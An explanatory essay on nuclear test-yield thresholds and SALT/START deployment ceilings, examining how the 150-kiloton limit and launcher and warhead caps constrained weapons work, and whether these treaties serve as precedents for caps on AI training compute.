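# Nuclear test thresholds and warhead stockpile limits as precedents for caps on AI compute

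## What do a test threshold and a stockpile limit each restrict?

A nuclear test threshold limits the yield of any single test, meaning the energy the explosion releases. A stockpile limit caps how many launchers or warheads a country may hold or deploy. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) accepted both kinds of arms control and kept working on nuclear weapons while the limits applied. Some researchers who want governments to restrain artificial intelligence now cite these agreements as precedents for caps on compute, the computation used to build AI systems. Whether they are good precedents depends on what each limit stopped, which in turn depends on which part of a weapons programme it restricted.

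Yield is usually measured in kilotons, each equal to the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set its limit at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb but far below the largest tests the United States and the Soviet Union had already carried out. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) gives 15,000 kilotons for Castle Bravo, the most powerful American test, and about 50,000 for the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, the largest explosion anyone has produced. A modern warhead has two stages, and the nuclear explosion of the first sets off a larger one in the second.

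### Research, testing, production, deployment

A new warhead goes through four steps: research, testing, production and deployment. In research, physicists and engineers work out a design with calculations, computer models and laboratory experiments. In testing, they explode a device and compare the result with their prediction. In production, factories build copies, and in deployment, the armed forces put those copies on missiles, submarines and bombers, ready for use. The steps don't always run in order, since a disappointing test sends designers back to their calculations and old warheads return to the factory for repair. Governments also divide the work differently. In the United States, the military handles deployment, and James Lindsay's *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, lists research, development, production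 and maintenance among the Department of Energy's duties.

The test threshold in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) restricts only explosions. None of the treaty's five articles limits research, production or the number of weapons in service. A laboratory could still study a 500-kiloton design on paper, a factory could lawfully build it, and an air force could keep bombs of that size tested years before.

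The test threshold prevented designers from proving a large new weapon by exploding it at full yield. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) considered this loss militarily important. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* explains that neither side could any longer test a weapon beyond the fractional-megaton range (a megaton is 1,000 kilotons), and that the explosive power of reliable, tested warheads mattered for a first strike. A limit on testing can therefore affect deployment indirectly, presumably because commanders hesitate to rely on a weapon that nobody has seen work. We would need evidence beyond the treaty text to know how strong this effect is.

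A stockpile limit restricts deployment. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced ceilings on launchers, the silos and submarine tubes from which missiles are fired. The later Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) added ceilings on deployed warheads. Under New START, the 2010 agreement, a warhead taken off a deployed missile and put into storage no longer counted, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* points out. The term "stockpile limit" is therefore slightly too broad, because neither country had to cap its whole stock of warheads. Both could also keep improving their weapons, since Article V of the *New START Treaty* expressly permits modernization and replacement within the agreed numbers.

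*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) similarly separates test bans from the US–Soviet arms limitation treaties, which covered "ready-to-use" weapons. It also separates both from the nonproliferation treaties, under which most states have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons.

A single treaty can cover several steps at once. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the UN approved in 2017, bans developing, testing, possessing, transferring and using nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state opposed it and boycotted the negotiations, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Weapon Test Bans* (2017). Those states have accepted only narrower measures.

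| Year | Measure | What it restricts | Step affected | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Testing | In force |
| 1972 | SALT I Interim Agreement | Number of US and Soviet long-range missile launchers | Deployment | Five-year freeze; lapsed |
| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Testing | Limit applied from 1976; in force since 1990 |
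| 1979 | SALT II | Number of launchers and heavy bombers | Deployment | Never in force |
| 1991 | START I | Deployed missiles and bombers, and the warheads attributed to them | Deployment | In force 1994–2009 |
| 1992 | US testing moratorium | All US nuclear test explosions | Testing | Still observed |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | All nuclear explosions | Testing | Not in force |
| 2010 | New START | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers, plus launchers | Deployment | In force 2011–2026 |

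The limits in the deployment rows are no longer in force. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen that November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps toward limits on arsenals, as Xiaodon Liang reported in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

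The testing agreements in the table have lasted better, even though the most ambitious of them is not legally binding. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed the comprehensive test ban and 179 had ratified it. It cannot enter into force until all of 44 named states sign and ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States, have not done so. Most of the world still behaves as if it applied. Lindsay counts North Korea as the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century. In October 2025 President Trump announced an order to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. But Energy Secretary Chris Wright denied any plan to resume testing, and no American test had followed eleven months later.

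Reacting to that announcement, experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that if the United States resumed full tests, other nations would do the same and get a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. Their view suggests that designers can still learn from explosions, even though American laboratories have managed without them for decades.

### Two test limits, one after the other

There were two successive limits on the yield of nuclear tests, and the laboratories responded to them quite differently. People often mistakenly describe them as a single limit that weapons designers got around with computers.

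The partial ban of 1963 preceded both limits. It restricted where a country could test but not how large the explosion could be, and testing moved underground. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) notes that all the nuclear weapon states kept testing there to develop new weapons, and FAS records that both superpowers conducted many tests above 150 kilotons during the 1960s. The 150-kiloton threshold therefore prohibited tests of a size that both countries had been conducting.

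The 150-kiloton limit took effect on 31 March 1976, almost two years after the two countries signed the treaty. Neither had ratified it, but each announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit in the meantime. The United States kept testing under the limit until 1992. Its laboratories needed no substitute for testing because they could still explode weapons with up to about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

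The American limit then fell to zero. The United States has carried out no nuclear explosive test since 1992, and it reads the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) as a zero-yield standard, under which no test may produce a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that all five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) share this reading. The United States accuses China and Russia of breaking this standard with very low-yield tests, including a Chinese one in June 2020. Nobody has independently confirmed the accusations, and the seismic data on the 2020 event are inconclusive.

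American laboratories had to find substitutes for nuclear explosions only in this second period. They turned to simulation and to subcritical experiments, which use chemical explosives to compress plutonium or uranium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

Any argument from these precedents has to account for which limit was in force at the time. After 1992, American laboratories maintained warheads with computers and subcritical experiments. This is evidence about working under a total ban on explosions, but not about how much a 150-kiloton ceiling slowed weapons designers. Similarly, a warhead that designers developed in the 1980s with the help of 100-kiloton tests is not evidence that they could have managed with no tests at all.

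### Training runs, FLOP and AI chips

A modern AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets them. The computer repeatedly feeds the model data, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce those errors. Developers usually start with one very large run and follow it with smaller ones that refine the model for particular uses.

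The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, a three followed by 24 zeros.

Most of this arithmetic happens on AI chips, which are processors specialised for doing many simple calculations in parallel. The standard chip for comparing capacity is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. An "H100-equivalent" is that much computing capacity, whatever chips supply it.

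FLOP and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) look almost the same on the page and measure different things. FLOP is a quantity, the total work that a run has consumed, like the litres in a bathtub. FLOP/s is a rate and belongs to the hardware, like the litres per minute that come out of the tap. Time connects the two:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

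*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 16 H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Each chip can reach about 2×10¹⁵ FLOP/s in an 8-bit format. At half that rate, which the example assumes, the 16 chips together deliver about 1.6×10¹⁶ FLOP/s. A run of 10²² FLOP then takes 7.3 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes two years. With a thousand times as many chips and the same efficiency, the two-year run would take less than 18 hours.

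A per-run cap limits the number of FLOP used in any single training run, but not how many chips the developer owns. An aggregate compute limit restricts the hardware that an actor or country may hold or use, and its natural unit is the H100-equivalent, which measures a rate of computation. A hardware limit alone does not cap the size of a run, because the owner can train for longer, though in practice two years is a long wait in a field that moves this fast.

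### Why anyone compares the two fields

Nuclear arms control is an appealing precedent partly because rivals have long checked each other's compliance. Baker's case for the comparison rests on verification. An AI treaty would probably have to bind companies as well as governments, protect secrets, catch well-resourced cheats and track nationwide inventories of equipment that also has innocent uses, and nuclear inspectors have faced versions of all these problems. But Baker also notes that states have cared more about nuclear security than they now care about AI security, so they are likely to accept less intrusion for an AI treaty.

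Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would, among many other measures, prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They cite both the 1974 treaty and START as precedents for this prohibition. They use the 1974 treaty as an example of a numerical cap on a single event, and they credit it with having at least somewhat hindered the development of larger, more destructive warheads. They use START as an example of a limit set below what the parties already had, since it required each side to phase out more than four thousand warheads.

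The stockpile limit is a looser precedent than the test threshold. Scher and colleagues describe START as limiting the sizes of nuclear stockpiles, but the U.S. State Department's *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* caps warheads "attributed to" deployed missiles and bombers. START does show that rivals will sometimes agree to limits below their current levels. Because it didn't limit nuclear experiments, it can't show whether limiting one kind of experiment holds back the research around it.

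The 150-kiloton threshold stopped the largest nuclear tests, but designers could still do research and test below the limit. Scher and colleagues expect something similar in AI, where systems could become more capable through better algorithms and software even if large training runs were prohibited. This algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to reach a given capability, so their proposal restricts some AI research as well as training.

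AI research would probably continue under a per-run cap, since people generally keep running experiments that remain legal. It is harder to predict whether work on smaller runs would eventually produce the capabilities the cap is meant to prevent, and it is unclear whether the nuclear record can help with that prediction.

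## How did weapons development continue under the 150-kiloton limit?

The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more than 200 nuclear tests after the 150-kiloton limit took effect, and both kept putting new warheads into service. American officials had chosen the number partly because they wanted to push Soviet weapons towards lower yields without stopping work at their own laboratories. The limit did end full-yield tests of the largest warheads, so American designers reused older designs and tested at reduced yield.

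### How 150 kilotons became the limit

Ernest Graves, the Army general who oversaw military work at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), recalled in an oral history that the original proposal was for a 50-kiloton limit. Graves had the AEC's weapons laboratories study the idea, and they concluded that such a limit would be a real problem for improving designs. Their concern was largely about cost, because halving a warhead's weight at the same yield allows the whole missile to be smaller and cheaper. Graves credited these objections with raising the threshold to 150 kilotons.

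American diplomatic records from 1974 support part of this account. That March, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's memo *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip* gave Secretary of State Henry Kissinger three possible limits, each expressed as a seismic magnitude, which measures the strength of the signal an explosion sends through the earth. The highest would have allowed about 140 kilotons in hard rock, the middle one 5 kilotons in hard rock or 50 in soft rock, and the lowest between 2 and 20 kilotons. Graves may have been remembering the top of the middle range, but the memo doesn't show that anyone formally proposed 50 kilotons.

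By June the American position was well above that. Kissinger (1974), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, told the agencies that the threshold had to be at least 100 kilotons. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Kissinger then told President Nixon that the American side had set it "for now at 150 kilotons". The weapons agencies wanted an even higher limit. The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) called for a threshold of magnitude 5.8, with five tests a year above it for a limited period. The agencies did push for a higher limit, as Graves remembered, but none of these records shows that their objections produced the final number.

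*On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev 2007) describes the limit being negotiated down rather than up. Roland Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, heard the story ten years later from Kissinger's former aide William Hyland. Hyland said that the US military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger and Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko settled on 200, and Nixon then insisted on 150 at the Moscow summit. Timerbaev was not present for the final bargain but thought the story fairly reliable.

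The American record of the summit fits the end of Hyland's story better than the middle. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger describes 150 kilotons as the American proposal, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev accepts it as "a big concession on our part", and nobody mentions 200. The two recollections are still compatible if 150 was a compromise between American officials who wanted a low limit and a military that wanted a very high one.

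The origin of the 150-kiloton figure is less clear than Kissinger's reasons for wanting a threshold. He told Nixon that it would push Soviet programmes towards lower yields, let the United States continue a "vigorous" testing programme and keep the weapons laboratories viable. According to the Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing*, the American programme had declined so far during the complete halt in testing of 1958–61 that it needed well over a year to conduct a significant developmental test.

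Weapons work continued under the 150-kiloton limit because the American negotiators intended it to, which makes the treaty an awkward precedent for a cap meant to hold research back. A 5-kiloton limit would have been a much harder test of what designers could do without large explosions.

The Soviet side proposed unrestricted testing only below 5 or 10 kilotons, with a quota on tests between that level and an upper limit. The Americans rejected the quota because they thought a country could cheat by setting off several devices at once. In the end the two sides promised only to keep the number of tests to a minimum, which they did not define.

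### The rush before March 1976

The limit took effect almost 21 months after the treaty was signed in July 1974, which gave both countries time to finish their large tests. Kissinger's June memorandum had ordered the AEC and the Defense Department to plan a programme to complete all essential testing above 100 kilotons by January 1976. The two agencies wanted until July, and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the National Security Council that three warheads could be ready by then. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the Soviet Union had rushed through its tests before the 1963 ban. When Nixon suggested that the United States could accelerate too, Schlesinger answered that it already planned to, with an emphasis on yields above the threshold.

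In Moscow, Gromyko and Kissinger bargained over when the limit would take effect. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the last session, Gromyko first proposed 1 January 1976, which Kissinger called impossible. Kissinger suggested 27 May, Gromyko offered 1 March, Kissinger countered with 15 April, and they settled on 31 March.

The American laboratories used the time before the limit took effect to conduct high-yield tests. Graves recalled insisting on 18 months and getting extra money for these tests, and judged the programme a success overall even though the laboratories had difficulty completing it. The United States was still conducting a series of high-yield tests in March 1976, the last month before the limit. There is less evidence that the Soviet Union rushed to test before the limit. CIA director William Colby reported no sign of a rush in June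 1974, but the two countries had not yet agreed on a threshold, so his report is weak evidence about the following 21 months.

The rush to test before the 150-kiloton limit took effect gave American designers recent full-yield data, which partly explains how they continued to develop weapons under the limit.

### What designers could still do

American testing continued at a steady pace. In *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*, von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) put the average at about 20 tests a year between 1970 and 1985, a period that began before the limit took effect. They estimated that only about one test a year concerned the reliability of weapons already in the stockpile; the main purpose of testing was to develop new ones.

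The limit applied to the size of explosions, so designers could still look for new kinds of weapon as long as their experiments were small enough. In 1985 C. Paul Robinson of Los Alamos, one of the two American design laboratories, told Congress that continued testing would help develop warheads that burrow into the ground and weapons that destroy electronics with microwaves. Advocates of testing also spoke of an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion.

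The limit affected which yields American designers tested. Yields between 1980 and 1984 fell into two clusters, one between 5 and 15 kilotons and the other close to the limit. Von Hippel and colleagues attributed the upper cluster to the treaty. Designers would have had less reason to test so close to 150 kilotons if they had no use for larger explosions.

Much weapons development could continue under the 150-kiloton limit partly because designers could still test the first stage of even a megaton warhead at full strength. This stage, called the primary, is a fission explosion. Most primaries are boosted, meaning that they use a small amount of fusion fuel to increase their yield. Von Hippel and colleagues estimated that boosting becomes practical at about one kiloton and that a primary needs about ten kilotons to ignite a high-yield second stage. Tests of primaries were valuable because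 most of the reliability problems the laboratories found in the stockpile involved boosting.

The second stage was harder. For a warhead above 150 kilotons, designers could explode a version altered to release less energy and then calculate how the full weapon would behave. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had predicted in March 1974 that a threshold would inhibit but not prevent improvements to larger weapons, because designers could test some improvements at reduced yield.

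Between 1983 and 1990, three American weapons entered service that could not lawfully be tested at full yield. The W87 warhead for the MX missile has a yield of about 300 kilotons, twice the limit. The W88 for the Trident II submarine missile has a yield of about 455 kilotons, three times the limit, and the B83 bomb has a yield of up to 1,200 kilotons, eight times the limit.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed ratification, reported in *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) that the MX and Trident II warheads used older, less advanced designs because the laboratories had been able to test those at full yield before the limit. It added that no one could test the final, deployed form of either warhead, or of the new bomb for the B-52, at full yield. The report could describe only plans for the Trident II, since the missile did not go to sea until 1990.

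Certification therefore seems to have relied on old full-yield results, new tests of primaries, reduced-yield tests and calculation. The laboratories did not think calculation alone was enough. Donald Kerr, who later directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1978 that there was no way to simulate a weapon's performance experimentally. The new warheads show that designers could work around a yield limit while they were still conducting about 20 explosions a year below it.

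### What the limit stopped

The clearest loss was the ability to proof-test weapons above 150 kilotons at full yield. The Heritage Foundation considered this serious because even slight design changes can dramatically alter a weapon's performance. It also warned that the laboratories would be unable to repair a stockpiled weapon if diagnosing its fault required a test above 150 kilotons.

The limit also made entirely new high-yield designs much harder to develop, because a multi-megaton weapon would have had to enter service after being tested only at a small fraction of its yield. Two senior officials at Livermore, the other American design laboratory, argued in 1983 that the treaty had caused the apparent plateau in weapons technology and that designers still had plenty of ideas to try.

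They had an interest in saying so, and other evidence suggests that the lost work mattered less by then. Timerbaev writes that both countries had essentially finished developing their highest-yield warheads by the early 1970s. Between 1969 and 1973, the United States exploded seven devices above 150 kilotons, according to press figures, and the Soviet Union exploded 18, according to official figures. Together they averaged five a year, a small share of all their tests. Schlesinger told Nixon in 1974 that better warheads no longer set the pace of weapons development, and that accuracy and re-entry vehicles (the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) mattered more. He even thought that stopping testing altogether would not severely damage the United States.

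If that is right, designers coped with the limit partly because it restricted a line of work that was already nearing its end. Schlesinger thought a halt in the 1950s would have done severe damage, and the same ceiling then would probably have hindered both countries far more than it later did.

### How a lawful test could look like a violation

Each country had to estimate the yield of the other's explosions from seismometers thousands of kilometres away, and explosions of the same yield give different readings depending on the surrounding rock and the path the waves take. Critics of the treaty put the uncertainty at a factor of two in either direction.

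Suppose that the Soviet Union exploded exactly 150 kilotons in hard rock. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt matched magnitude 5.75 with about 140 kilotons in hard rock, and magnitude 4.5 with about 5. Joining those two points gives a rough conversion:

magnitude = 3.9 + 0.86 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

By this rule, a 150-kiloton explosion should register a magnitude of about 5.77. If the rock along the path carries seismic waves a little better than the analyst assumes, the reading might be 6.03. That converts to 300 kilotons, so a lawful test would appear to be twice the limit. An equal error in the other direction gives 5.51, or about 75 kilotons. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of about a quarter of a unit doubles or halves the estimate.

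Designers also could not predict the yields of their own tests exactly, so if they aimed for 150 kilotons, some explosions would come out slightly higher. In *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, recorded the American government's 1976 proposal for handling this. One or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation, but they would be a cause for concern and either side could ask for consultations. Scowcroft told the American negotiator not to commit to any figure for "slight". The United States would meanwhile test at design yields up to 150 kilotons.

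Disputes over Soviet compliance began almost at once. In 1976, American instruments recorded Soviet tests that seemed well above the limit. The next year, the Carter administration told analysts to correct for differences in the rock (known as path bias), which cut the estimates roughly in half. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, objected that some of the tests had appeared to reach 400 kilotons under the original method. In January 1984, President Reagan reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations, but acknowledged that the evidence was ambiguous.

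The Heritage Foundation's comparison of Soviet tests was a better argument than the raw yield estimates. Explosions at the same site share the same path bias, so analysts can compare their yields even if they cannot establish the true yield of any of them. Soviet tests after 1978 appeared about twice as large as those of 1976–78. If the earlier tests were near 150 kilotons, the later ones had to be near 300. For the later tests to be lawful, the Soviet Union must have spent almost three years testing at no more than half the permitted yield, which the foundation found very hard to believe.

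That last step is a judgement about Soviet behaviour and is weaker than the comparison of signals. A government that doubted its ability to predict yields, or expected the other side to misread them, could have had good reason to keep its yields low at first. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had expected the United States to do that, but they expected the Soviet Union to test up to the limit.

The treaty's protocol offered a partial remedy by requiring the two countries to exchange geological data and the true yields of two past explosions at each distinct test area, so that each could calibrate its instruments for the other's sites. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and the Reagan administration refused to ratify the treaty until verification improved. The Heritage Foundation doubted that the exchange would help even then, because the Soviet Union could supply false yields.

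Peaceful nuclear explosions had held up ratification before that. The Soviet Union used them for jobs such as underground gas storage and canal experiments, and Timerbaev counts 124 of them between 1965 and 1988. Since nobody could tell one from a weapons test, Kissinger would not complete ratification until a second agreement covered them. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the day before the final bargaining session, he also warned that yield estimates for explosions away from the regular test sites could be off by a factor of two to three. The second treaty, signed in May 1976, set the same 150-kiloton limit for any individual peaceful explosion.

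The cheating dispute eased only when the two countries began measuring each other's explosions at the test sites. In August 1988 Soviet scientists monitored an American test in Nevada, and the next month American scientists monitored a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. They used a cable buried near the device to measure how fast the shock wave crushed the surrounding rock, which gives a much closer estimate of the yield. The United States had proposed this method years earlier, but Moscow had rejected it. American seismologists now had a Soviet explosion of known size, and the result supported the path-bias correction over the higher estimates.

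A new protocol combined this method with seismic monitoring and on-site inspection, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, according to the Arms Control Association. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier. Both countries had observed the limit, or said they had, for more than 14 years without the checks that made it verifiable.

### Too high to matter, or unfair to the United States?

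Critics attacked the limit even before Nixon left for Moscow. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought that a threshold of around 140 kilotons would make the treaty "an international laughing matter" unless the two sides committed to lowering it. They called a threshold ban essentially cosmetic. Fred Iklé, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Nixon that people would see a high threshold as no limit at all. Schlesinger said that the difference between 75 and 150 kilotons was not very great for the United States, and that a lower limit might even benefit it.

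Kissinger replied that a threshold would force Soviet designers towards lower yields, and that 150 kilotons was at least low enough to be meaningful. He thought a 500-kiloton limit would be practically meaningless, given that yield estimates were uncertain by a factor of one and a half to two. He also wanted the treaty to mention a possible downward revision when it came up for review after five years. Gromyko had those words removed. Both men agreed that either side could still raise the matter, but the threshold was never lowered.

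The opposite complaint was that the treaty favoured the Soviet Union. Soviet missiles could carry much heavier payloads, and American designers had compensated with accuracy and with warheads that produced more yield per kilogram. Schlesinger argued that a threshold would prevent further progress of this kind while allowing Soviet designers to catch up at lower yields, where the United States was ahead. Ten years later the Heritage Foundation made a similar case. It wanted larger American warheads to destroy reinforced Soviet missile silos, and argued that greater accuracy could not always make up for a lower yield.

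Kissinger thought the asymmetry favoured America. He expected a ban on large tests to stop Soviet designers from developing bigger warheads for their bigger missiles, and to preserve the American lead in efficient design. Schlesinger answered that the lead was in lower yields, "an area still open to the Soviets for further work". Nixon argued that Congress would restrain American weapons programmes whatever happened, so a treaty that restrained Soviet ones was a net gain.

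Schlesinger had the stronger technical argument, since a threshold cannot preserve a lead in designs with yields below it. But the military advantage to either side was probably small. Washington had expected a threshold mainly to prevent the warheads for the Soviet Union's new missiles, but Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had concluded in March that these had probably already been tested. If so, much of the advantage Heritage later complained about also predated the limit.

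### A one-kiloton limit

In the 1980s some members of Congress wanted a threshold that designers would find much harder to work around. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for American tests above one kiloton, provided that the Soviet Union observed the same limit and accepted seismic stations on its territory. Negotiators dropped the measure from the final bill, and the House passed it again in May 1987. A Senate version would also have allowed a small quota of tests up to 15 kilotons.

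In the autumn of 1987, von Hippel and colleagues examined the effects of two lower limits in the journal *International Security*. One was a strict one-kiloton threshold, and the other also allowed about one larger test a year, at 5 to 15 kilotons. The larger tests were meant to answer the laboratories' argument that they needed to check the primaries of existing weapons.

| Limit | What designers could still do | What they would lose |
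|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons, as in the 1974 treaty | Test primaries at full yield; test larger weapons at reduced yield | Full-yield tests of larger weapons |
| 1 kiloton | Most safety work and most tests of how equipment survives a nuclear blast; work on exotic sub-kiloton weapons | New types of weapon above a few kilotons; full-yield tests of most primaries |
| 1 kiloton, plus about one test a year at 5–15 kilotons | All of the above, plus reliability tests at the previous rate; slow progress on new weapons up to perhaps 30 kilotons | Most development of new types of warhead |

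The quota could allow enough reliability tests and still block most new weapons, because developing a warhead takes far more tests than checking reliability. The United States was conducting about one reliability test a year, while certifying even a modestly improved warhead typically took about ten tests. Those ten tests took half a year at a rate of 20 a year but would take a decade at one a year, even if the laboratories did no reliability tests during that time.

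Tests of how equipment withstands nuclear effects would have been affected much less. A warhead casing 40 metres from a one-kiloton explosion receives about the same radiation as one 500 metres from a 150-kiloton explosion, because radiation weakens with the square of the distance. Most of these tests already used low yields because smaller explosions cost less.

Some weapons officials accepted the distinction between maintaining warheads and improving them. Agnew wrote in 1977 that tests below 5 or 10 kilotons could do little to improve, as opposed to maintain, America's strategic position. Harold Brown, a former defence secretary and director of Livermore, told von Hippel's co-author Christopher Paine in 1987 that he could support a few tests a year at 10 to 15 kilotons, with all others at one or two.

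Von Hippel and colleagues acknowledged that even under a one-kiloton limit, designers could develop new sub-kiloton weapons and explore physics that would help them build larger ones if the treaty collapsed. The physicist Richard Garwin wanted to permit only explosions small enough to take place safely inside an occupied building. A one-kiloton limit would also have been harder to verify. With 25 to 30 seismic stations in each country, experts expected to detect explosions of a few kilotons even if the tester muffled them in an underground cavern, and perhaps some below one kiloton. Measuring their yields precisely enough to settle an accusation would have been harder than detecting them, as the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit had shown.

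Congress never enacted the one-kiloton limit.

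## What did SALT and START limit, and what did they leave free?

While weapons designers worked under the 150-kiloton limit, American and Soviet diplomats negotiated separate ceilings on weapons ready for use. Both sides largely kept to these ceilings, but the number of strategic warheads (those for long-range attack on the other country) kept rising until the late 1980s. The negotiators' choice of what to count explains much of this rise.

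| Agreement | What it counted | Limits for each side | What stayed outside the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Missile launchers | No new land-based launchers; up to 710 American and 950 Soviet submarine launchers | Bombers; the number of warheads on each missile |
| SALT II (1979) | Launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250; at most 1,200 missiles with multiple warheads | The total number of warheads |
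| START I (1991) | Deployed missiles and bombers, and the warheads attributed to them | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | Stored warheads; many bomber weapons |
| New START (2010) | Warheads, missiles and bombers in deployment, plus empty launchers | 1,550 warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers in all | Stored warheads; most bomber weapons; short-range weapons |

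### Launchers and MIRVs

SALT I let each side add submarine launchers only by giving up older ones. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the United States had 656 launchers on 41 submarines and could reach 710 on 44 if it retired 54 old land-based launchers. The Soviet Union could go from 740 to 950 in a similar way. Launchers were practical to count because satellites could photograph silos and submarines, but satellite photographs could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone.

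That mattered because of MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile and send each to its own target. The first American missile with MIRVs, the Minuteman III, went on alert in August 1970, almost two years before SALT I. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, record that by July 1975 the United States had 550 of them, each with up to three warheads, alongside 450 single-warhead Minuteman IIs. Suppose that all 1,000 Minuteman launchers had previously held single-warhead missiles:

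before: 1,000 launchers × 1 warhead = 1,000 warheads

after: (450 × 1) + (550 × 3) = 2,100 warheads

The 550 converted launchers now held three times as many warheads, but the number of launchers had not changed. The real total was ten lower, because ten Minuteman IIs carried radio transmitters for broadcasting launch orders. A limit on the number of AI chips that ignored each chip's performance would have the same weakness.

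The change at sea was larger. The Navy put the new Poseidon missile on 31 submarines with 16 tubes each, for a total of 496 launchers. Norris and Cochran think the missiles probably carried nine warheads on average, or about 4,460 in all. The older Polaris missile carried at most three warheads, and many analysts counted them as one because a crew couldn't aim them separately.

The Minuteman III was already in service, so the treaty did not cause this. But once the treaty froze launchers, adding warheads to each missile was the obvious way to enlarge a missile force. The Soviet Union followed a few years later. Norris and Cochran estimate that it had 2,550 strategic warheads at the end of 1972, 6,700 at the end of 1979 and 11,540 at the peak in 1989. The two had to assume that most Soviet missiles carried their maximum number of warheads, so the later figures may be somewhat high.

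### SALT II and the missiles that carried MIRVs

The SALT II negotiators tried to close this gap. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* caps launchers and bombers at 2,400 in total, dropping to 2,250 in 1981. Within that total, no more than 1,320 could be MIRVed missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Of those, no more than 1,200 could be MIRVed missiles, and no more than 820 of the MIRVed missiles could be land-based.

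Since neither side could look inside the other's missiles, SALT II counted launchers by type. If a country had tested a type of launcher with MIRVed missiles, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed. The treaty also barred each side from putting more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had tested by 1 May 1979. It allowed no more than ten warheads on a new land-based missile and 14 on any submarine-launched missile.

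Rules like these depend on fine definitions. The American Trident I missile could carry eight warheads, and the Navy intended to deploy it that way. Norris and Cochran explain that its official figure was seven because test flights before the cut-off date had released only seven, and simulated releases did not count.

In data that the two governments agreed for November 1978, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the American launchers and bombers add up to 2,284 and the Soviet ones to 2,504. To reach the lower ceiling, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 and the United States 34. The American total included several hundred B-52s that the Air Force had already put into storage.

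The MIRV ceiling was looser still. The United States had 1,046 MIRVed missiles and the Soviet Union 704, so both could lawfully add more. The Soviet Union used most of its room to add land-based missiles. Its three main types of MIRVed land-based missile numbered 150, 308 and 360 at full deployment, or 818 in total, two short of the ceiling of 820. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the limit seems to have stopped the Soviet build-up of these missiles, but only after their number had grown by more than 40 per cent.

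Neither country ratified SALT II, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that both honoured its terms until 1986. In June 1985 the White House announced that it would dismantle a missile submarine to stay under the treaty's MIRV ceiling, and the Navy deactivated the USS *Sam Rayburn* that September.

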